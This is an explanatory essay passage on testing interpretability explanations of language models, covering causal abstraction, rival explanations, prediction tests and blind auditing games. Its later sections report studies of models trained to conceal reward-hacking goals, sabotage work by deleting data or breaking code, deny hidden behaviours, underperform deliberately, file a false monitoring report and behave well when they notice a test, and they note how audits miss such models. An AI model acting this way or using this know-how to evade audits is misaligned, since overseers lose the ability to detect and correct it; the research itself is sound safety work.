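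The penalty rules out the empty explanation, but someone has to choose its size. Suppose one explanation recovers 85% with 10 dimensions and another recovers 95% with 110. The shorter one scores higher if the penalty is more than 0.1 percentage points per dimension, and the longer one scores higher if it is less. Nothing in the network determines the right penalty. The adversary seems more useful for safety, because it searches for what an explanation has left out instead of rewarding it for being short. However, it can find only omissions that make a difference on the dataset used.

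### Causal abstraction and the subspace illusion

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that behaviour stays the same when it should. A related approach, causal abstraction, also checks that behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this approach in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

The researcher starts with a simple model *H* of what the network supposedly does, and links one of its variables, *V*, to a part *S* of the network *N*. In the refusal example, *V* could be whether the question contains a violent word. The researcher then takes a base input *b*, such as "How do I stop a Java process?", and a source input *s*, such as one that mentions killing time. In *H*, they set *V* to the value it has for the source input, and *H* now predicts a refusal. In the network, they give *S* the activations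 it has for the source input and see whether the model refuses. The usual score is the proportion of pairs for which the two agree:

*N(b; S ← S(s)) = H(b; V ← V(s))*.

Researchers first have to decide which part of the network to link to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that if they test the wrong links, they may miss a structure that exists. One solution is to have an algorithm search for a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of many units) that gives a high score, but this search can also go wrong.

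Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *a* and *b* are the activations on two inputs, the patched activations are

*b + (v · a − v · b) v*.

This intervention changes only how far the activations extend along *v*. A network might have two units. The first is +1 for violent questions and −1 for others, but no later layer uses it. The second would cause a refusal if it rose to 1, but it is 0 for every ordinary question. Neither unit explains any of the network's refusals, which have another cause.

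Let *a* = (1, 0) for a violent question, *b* = (−1, 0) for a harmless one, and *v* = (1, 1)/√2, a direction halfway between the two units. The formula gives (0, 1). The second unit is now at 1, so the model refuses the harmless question. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that the direction is where the network represents violent wording. Replacing *both* units with their values for the violent question gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the model's behaviour. The direction worked only because it connected the first unit, which varies with the question but has no effect on the output, to the second, which affects the output but normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues reported that the illusion also occurs in practice, including in the indirect-object task.

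Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024. They argued that Makelov and colleagues had defined an illusion so broadly that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as one. They also thought that the illusions found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply gives good reason not to dismiss every direction that can be split into an inactive and an unused component, since networks often spread information over many units. But the two-unit example is still an illusion, and researchers can easily check for such cases by also patching the whole component. They should suspect an illusion if that has much less effect than patching one direction within it.

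### A framework with five dimensions

Circuit researchers have often chosen their own tests. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies and found that no two used the same methods. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every explanation on five dimensions, so that a good result on one can't hide a poor result on another.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to each part matches that part's measured effect | Correlate the two across many inputs |
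| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Count the inputs on which the named parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Repeat with new random seeds and reworded questions |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Remove them, isolate them, and check for effects on other behaviours |
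| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Compare how well people predict the model with and without it |

A refusal circuit could do well on sufficiency and badly on specificity. For instance, if the model couldn't write grammatical sentences without the circuit, removing it would stop refusals only because it damaged the model's writing in general. The last dimension requires testing people's predictions, so a team can't satisfy it by saying the explanation makes sense to them.

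Barez and colleagues also set out a procedure in which researchers define the model, the behaviour and what counts as success, choose baselines such as random directions or single neurons, and apply their method under several settings. Researchers then evaluate all five dimensions and report failures and unexplained behaviour along with favourable results. The reporting requirement may be the most valuable part, because interpretability researchers often publish selected examples without saying how many others failed.

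They acknowledge the framework's limits. Other formulas may suit some purposes better, and the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Full evaluations could require too many resources for large studies, and tests with people are slow and subjective. A method may also do well on one task, such as recalling facts, but badly on another, such as reasoning.

The framework has two further weaknesses as support for a safety claim. Most of its measures are averages over chosen inputs, so an explanation could score well on all five dimensions and still be wrong about a rare dangerous request. The researcher also chooses the replacement activations for the necessity and sufficiency scores, and this choice greatly changed the GPT-2 circuit's score. A developer could try several and report only the one that gives the best score, so an assessor should ask for the choice in writing before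 anyone runs the test.

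## When different explanations pass the same tests

A developer could test an explanation of a model honestly and report every result, and a different explanation could still pass the same tests just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks. In this sense, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes, once researchers have fixed which behaviour to explain and what counts as passing.

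Two explanations can differ without conflicting if they answer different questions or one leaves out more detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore looked for explanations that answered the same question under the same rules but proposed different algorithms, or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer could go through every possible circuit.

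They first searched for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

Next they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms, swapping activations between inputs to find groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

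When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals probably exaggerate the variety, since many of the circuits may differ only by a connection or two. Two different algorithms that both get a perfect score are harder to dismiss. XOR is also a very simple task, with only four input combinations, so a test on it can't rule out many explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the improvement stopped at about four gates.

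Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, but researchers have found the same problem on a smaller scale. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. This is mildly reassuring, but a model may well be unsure about the borderline requests that interest an assessor.

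### Matching any algorithm to any network

In causal abstraction, researchers swap matching parts of an algorithm and a network to see whether both respond in the same way. Because networks spread information over many units, researchers often describe a layer's activations *h* in new coordinates first. They apply an alignment map *φ*, swap some of the new coordinates, and convert the result back:

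*h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))*.

The map has to be invertible, so that it loses no information. Most researchers also require it to be linear, which in practice means rotating the axes, but linearity isn't part of the definition of causal abstraction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction one can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

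1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts do.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are realistic for language models, though the third can fail in theory. The result holds because activations that identify the input exactly contain everything needed to run any algorithm on it. A sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from the activations and, after the swap, choose new activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then does the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

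In experiments, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to Pythia models with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights. This result goes further than the theorem, because a network with random weights can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry long before, arguing that if we can match physical states to a program's states however we like, almost any object runs almost any program. The usual reply is to restrict the matching. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. Linear maps are a plausible choice because later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information. In one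 of their examples, a network judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, and rotating its activations was enough to reveal the expected algorithm.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. As a Pythia model learned the task, the score with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the most complicated map scored nearly perfectly throughout. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have been doing part of the task. Relying on linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but researchers have found non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. If a model stored a dangerous trigger non-linearly, a search limited to linear maps could miss it.

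Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complicated map failed. An assessor can ask for this test without knowing how the network stores information. But neither safeguard guarantees a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches by linking steps directly to groups of neurons, without any complicated map.

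### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 is 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways a network could do such sums. To add modulo *p*, both place the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 around a circle, with *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k*.

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as one does when turning the hand of a clock, and reads off the answer. This requires multiplication. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for it to compute than products. The score for a possible answer *c* is

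clock: *cos(w(a + b − c))*

pizza: *|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))*.

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On a twelve-hour dial, this factor is 0.97 for 2 + 3 and zero for 1 + 7. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint but a different sum. A network can overcome this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

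Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add numbers modulo 59, and both learned to do it perfectly. The first had a simplified attention mechanism. After they removed all but three of its circles, its accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the other network still got everything right. When they isolated the circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They concluded that the first network used the pizza algorithm and the second used the clock algorithm.

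Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They downloaded the same two networks and looked at groups of neurons instead of one at a time. Both networks arranged pairs of numbers in nearly the same disc, as the pizza algorithm would. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clocks and pizzas as low-level versions of one abstract algorithm.

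The clock and the pizza are different algorithms, since they calculate different intermediate quantities and only one has trouble with opposite numbers. The dispute is about whether these two networks use different algorithms. They may share a representation and still use it somewhat differently, which would explain why removing circles harmed only one of them.

Two descriptions of a single computation, by contrast, predict the same outcome for every experiment. For example, a researcher could describe the pizza calculation as averaging two points or as adding them and halving the result, and anyone can translate one description into the other. If two explanations predict different outcomes for some intervention on a network, at most one of them is right about that network, so it is worth looking for such an intervention before arguing about which explanation is better.

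Researchers also have to repeat this work for each new model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined five language models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All were about 99% accurate on the indirect-object task, but by one standard, some needed two attention heads to do it and others needed three.

### Virtues for choosing between explanations

If several explanations pass every available test, researchers need other reasons to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such reasons from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call the result the Explanatory Virtues Framework.

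Bayesian accounts supply two criteria for judging explanations. These are accuracy, which is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and precision, which is higher when an explanation rules out more possibilities. Two further criteria are whether an explanation accounts for many observations together and whether it was plausible to begin with. Thomas Kuhn's work adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. Karl Popper and David Deutsch add falsifiability and being hard to vary, and Hempel adds the use of general laws.

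An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score on

*hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E*.

Suppose a developer says an AI system refuses requests because of their violent wording, then adds an exception for questions about airports. If the exception adds 20 bits to the explanation and makes the observed refusals 32 times more probable, which is worth 5 bits, the score falls by 15 bits and the exception is not worth adding. But this standard compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary.

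Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four methods by how far each takes the virtues into account, not by whether its explanations are true.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (grouping similar inputs or activations) | Testable, and simple if there are few groups | Gives no causal steps and is usually inaccurate for complex models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data; one set of features covers many activations | Researchers can add features without a clear reason |
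| Circuits | Testable by intervention | Rarely connects different tasks or appeals to general laws |
| Compact proofs (which turn an explanation into a guarantee about accuracy) | Rewards accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and cite the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the argument. The case is much stronger for some virtues than for others. An inconsistent explanation can't be true. Fruitfulness is good evidence, because a false explanation fitted to old data will often fail on new data. Falsifiability and precision make a successful prediction count for more, but they are not evidence in themselves.

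Simplicity is harder to justify. A simple explanation is easier to follow, but it is false if the network has memorised a long list of exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity (the number of things an explanation mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it), which can rank explanations differently. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Unification and general laws have a similar weakness, because they point to the truth only if the network reuses the same parts for different tasks.

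Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, which seems too generous. A feature can help a developer reduce refusals even if the developer is wrong about what it represents. For a safety claim, an assessor should give most weight to success on new data and use simplicity mainly to decide which explanation to test first.

### When rival explanations are dangerous

Physicists can describe a moving object with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. Méloux and colleagues note that the two theories refer to different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Competing explanations of a model are just as harmless if they agree on every permitted input. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, so a developer can check them all. If the network is used only as a calculator, it then doesn't matter whether it uses the "clock" or the "pizza"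 algorithm, unless someone later removes parts of the network to save memory.

Explanations that pass the same tests can still disagree about an untested input. For example, a developer might have tested how a model responds to violent wording and to the name of a dangerous chemical, but never to both at once.

| Violent wording | Dangerous chemical | Test result | "Refuse if either is present" | "Refuse if exactly one is present" |
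|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Yes | No | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| No | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Not tested | Refuses | Answers |

Both explanations fit all three results. The first is simpler and more plausible, but the second could be true if some part of the network suppresses refusals when both signals are strong. They differ only on the last row, which is probably the most dangerous kind of request. If a separate filter reliably blocked every such request, these requests would not be permitted inputs and the difference would be harmless.

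Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. If a developer tests 1,000 of them, 24 remain untested, and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different refusal rules still fit all the results. A correct account of the mechanism could eliminate nearly all of these rules, but only if the evidence for that account doesn't fit the dangerous rules equally well.

Evidence from one kind of input often doesn't carry over to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to the other in fewer than half the cases. Circuits derived from the same behaviour may also do different things. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits as evidence for official files, found that such circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

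Writing down a rival explanation shows the developer what to test next. In this case, the next test is a request that contains both violent wording and the name of the chemical. The developer could instead ask about the chemical alone and insert activations from a violent question, but that might create a combination that no real request produces, so the real request is the better test. An assessor should therefore ask for the best rival explanation that passed the same tests, and for the model's response to an input for which the two explanations predict different responses.

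## Testing understanding by prediction and by blind audit

A developer who runs a model to choose between two explanations can also test their own understanding by writing down the response they expect before the run. A more demanding test is a blind audit, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it.

### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that behavioural tests reveal a model's abilities better than its aims. To learn whether a model can copy itself to another computer, testers can train it on that task. The training rewards success, so the ability would be hard to hide. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims is already rewarded for behaving well, so training doesn't push it to stop pretending.

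Hubinger thought it might be harder to catch a deceptive model than to train an honest one, because testers would face a capable adversary. He also worried that badly chosen standards could do harm. If models were considered safe once they passed an outside test of behaviour, it could become almost impossible to get companies to work on deception.

He therefore wanted to evaluate developers as well as models. Developers would have to show that they understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". He set three requirements for such an evaluation:

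- It should accept any method of reaching understanding, including an account of how training shaped the model, and not only mechanistic interpretability.
- It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures.
- It should become stricter as models become more capable.

Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to build an evaluation like this, or had clearly understood any model well enough to pass one. In follow-up comments he suggested some possible components, such as asking developers to fix a failure only by *removing* training data. Developers can usually fix a particular failure by training on examples of the right behaviour, without knowing what caused it. To fix it by removing data, they have to know which examples the model learned it from.

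For example, a developer who thinks the model refuses the Python question because of the word "kill" could remove the harmful requests containing that word from the training data, retrain the model and ask again. If the model actually took the question to be about a snake, the developer would have to remove requests about hurting animals instead. The assessor would also need to check that the model still refuses dangerous requests, since a developer could also pass the test by deleting every refusal.

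A commenter pointed out that retraining a leading model for each failure would cost far too much. Hubinger agreed and hoped someone would find a cheap approximation. He also suggested that, if AI progress is slow enough, it might be enough for companies to explain each failure after it happens. That would be easier to enforce, but hindsight makes false explanations convincing, and Hubinger himself expected some failures would eventually be impossible to recover from.

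### How to run a prediction test

A prediction test doesn't require retraining. The developers first write down what they expect the model to do and which results would show that they are wrong, and give this to someone outside the team. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, similarly requires a report to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusions. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

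Next, someone else chooses inputs unlike those the developers studied. Choosing them well is difficult. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing one detail at a time can miss how causes combine, and that random edits often produce nonsense. A question can also be too distant from the original. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict from this whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, someone would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Safety assessors care most about unfamiliar inputs, but a wrong prediction about a very unfamiliar input may reveal little about the explanation.

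The assessor then scores the predictions and compares them with those of someone who has not seen the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measure the difference as

*gain = (A*<sub>with</sub> *− A*<sub>without</sub>*) / (1 − A*<sub>without</sub>*)*,

where *A* is the proportion of correct predictions. Suppose a team that has studied a refusal circuit predicts 180 of 200 responses correctly, while a team that has only chatted with the model predicts 170. The gain is (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 33%. The first team's 90% sounds impressive, but most of it requires no knowledge of the circuit.

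The comparison in a prediction test has to match the claim being tested. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor guesses a model's answer before and after reading an explanation, which isolates the explanation's effect. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) tests whether a model's activations can be used to predict, before it finishes reasoning, that it will solve a problem. It compares these predictions with those of BERT, which sees only the text. If BERT predicted success equally well, there would be no reason to attribute the result to the activations.

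### Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

Most recent studies of this kind test models' explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. The participants saw its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

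Explanations helped AI predictors much more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the AI's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Assessors therefore can't assume an explanation that helps an AI predictor will also help the official who has to read it.

Mayne and colleagues ran a larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other AI models then predicted what that model would say about a case that differed in one or two details. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, depending on the model.

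However, most of this gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. The researchers substituted an explanation by a model from another family, which had given the same answer but had no access to the original model. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the others. This small difference is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders don't.

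Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the two groups, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

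Explanations seem to help less with predicting unusual behaviour, which is more relevant to safety. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined strange behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five AI predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often false.

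AI predictors can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a simpler program would classify texts, such as whether it would label a biography as a dentist's or a surgeon's. They chose the texts so that the program misclassified about half of them, so a predictor that always gave the text's true label would score about 50%. On several sets of texts, predictors that had seen only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they could apparently guess many of the program's mistakes.

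Adding explanations made little difference, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. One method described the program's representation of a dentist with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words like "scholarship" and "professor". Predictors scored 71.2% with either description.

Researchers have tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing category names with labels like "Class 0". But when Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only revealed what these labels meant, it beat every real method. They recommend including such a fake as a comparison and testing on more of the cases the program gets wrong. For a chat model, an assessor could concentrate on requests where people who know similar models, but not this one, usually predict the wrong response.

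### Can a good predictor lack understanding?

Hubinger did not think prediction tests were enough. A developer could train a similar model, see what it does, and predict that the original will do the same, without understanding either model. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) makes the related point that if reproducing a network's outputs were enough to understand it, every network would be perfectly interpretable, because an identical copy would always reproduce them.

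An assessor can stop developers from using a similar model to make their predictions by having them write down their explanation and asking other people to predict from it. The explanation may still give away answers, though, as in the experiments with anonymous categories. Alternatively, the assessor could compare the developers' predictions with the similar model's and credit only the improvement. This standard is very strict, because a close copy may be almost impossible to beat on inputs that anyone can test. The copy is least useful for finding hidden flaws. If both models learned from the same data to misbehave when given a rare signal, the copy will behave perfectly until somebody happens to give it that signal.

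Hubinger's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that developers can test their predictions only on inputs they can produce, and the dangerous input may not be among them. His example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could behave well until the factors appear in its input, which would show that the world had changed since its training. Testers can't run this test because they don't know the factors. Even if developers correctly predict thousands of ordinary responses, it's unclear why this would make them good at predicting how the model responds to the factors.

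Developers can strengthen the evidence by predicting things that nobody could predict from the model's behaviour alone. If they repeatedly succeed where well-informed outsiders fail, they have probably learned something from the model's internals. But they might have learned only how the model handles grammar, which wouldn't help them find a hidden signal. Hubinger therefore wanted evaluations to address worst cases and not depend on a narrow set of inputs. Otherwise, he argued, they would have much the same weakness as the behavioural tests they were meant to improve on.

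### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals can serve as evaluations only if they are falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive. A claim is reproducible if it holds up when researchers repeat the work or use different kinds of input, and predictive if they can use it to predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tried yet.

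One of their examples is translating "the doctor" from English into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron could represent doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or it could represent men, which would not necessarily mean that. Both explanations are falsifiable, and researchers could repeatedly reproduce the evidence for either on similar sentences. To choose between them, the researchers need a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

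Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found none that met all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (which decide by way of concepts that experts have chosen) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps (which show the words a model draws on) | No | No | No |
| Probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

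Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on the text used to train them. Concept bottleneck models do better on falsifiability. In a study of knee X-rays, for example, experts could correct the model's concepts and improve its results. But concepts chosen for one task often don't transfer to another.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of whole families of methods, and they don't cover circuits. A particular study could do much better or worse than its family. Still, an assessor can use the three standards to reject weak claims quickly, but the standards don't resolve Hubinger's objection about inputs that nobody can produce.

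### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can approximate the search for hidden flaws in a real model with a blind audit, also called an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Because the flaw is known, everyone can see whether the auditors are right, which is rarely possible with a real model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored it during training, and trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the goal.

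That is a good result, but four teams and one flaw are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. People can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit, so in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), AI agents replayed the game many times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When another program combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents.

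In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing its models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, such as by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions without this training. An automated agent had about 2,100 conversations with each of the five models. A researcher who normally takes part in these audits then studied the results for up to two hours and correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs.

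Without the researcher, the automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage the company, but its average scores and summaries of thousands of conversations obscured this evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Average scores can therefore hide a dangerous model even when auditors already have the evidence.

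The audit was deliberately easy, because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. The researcher identified them from what they said and did, without needing to know how their networks produced that behaviour.

### Do auditors need to look inside?

AuditBench lets researchers compare methods on many flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

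| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

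The three best tools were black-box, meaning they work without access to the model's internals. In each of them, a second AI wrote a wide range of prompts and collected the results. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had been taught the behaviour through documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessions. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse.

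Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 through conversation alone. With two of the black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16. In another case, an autoencoder revealed a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests. But after seeing it, the investigator asked only general questions about coding.

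Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. A stronger investigator might have followed up the clue about programming tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use tools more effectively. In the 2025 replay of Anthropic's game, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. In another 2025 game, auditors without access to internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Whether auditors need this access therefore seems to depend on the flaw and how the model acquired it. A developer who says that interpretability made an audit more reliable should be able to show that the audit found more flaws than it would have with the best black-box tools.

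### From planted flaws to the next model

Hubinger objected that auditing games evaluate tools, not how well anyone understands a particular model. Finding most of the planted flaws in 56 models is evidence that a team has good tools and skilled auditors. If the same team finds nothing in a new model, the assessor still has to decide how strongly that suggests the model has no flaws.

How much a clean audit lowers the chance that a new model has a serious flaw depends heavily on which planted flaws the new model's flaw would resemble. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious flaw and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. On the easiest type of model in AuditBench, the best tool found 86.6% of the flaws. If a flaw in the new model would be equally easy to find, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 1.5%. On the hardest type, tools found 22.2%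 of the flaws on average, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. Nobody knows which type future models will resemble, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

Even these figures probably overstate how well an audit would work on a real model, because every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw and nine of the investigator's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. On a real model, a team with ten suspicions would have to work out which of them, if any, was true. Treutlein and colleagues' audit was more realistic in that two of the models had no planted sabotage. The researcher thought each of these two was less than 50% likely to be a saboteur, but still found some worrying behaviour. One, for example, had given a clearly false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another AI.

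Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with brief extra training on a narrow subject, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of the network's activations. A flaw that developed gradually during the main training could be spread more widely. Researchers can also only plant flaws they have thought of, and auditors who know a flaw exists will keep looking longer than those who suspect there isn't one.

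Natural flaws could in some ways be easier to find than planted ones. The models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw would normally lack this training. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed in about half of the conversations that tested for it. But a capable model that had reason to hide a flaw might hide it better than any model researchers have trained to keep a secret.

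A model might also recognise that it is being audited. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how closely automated audits resembled real use. The average score was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others, which is reassuring about those models, but less so about a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test.

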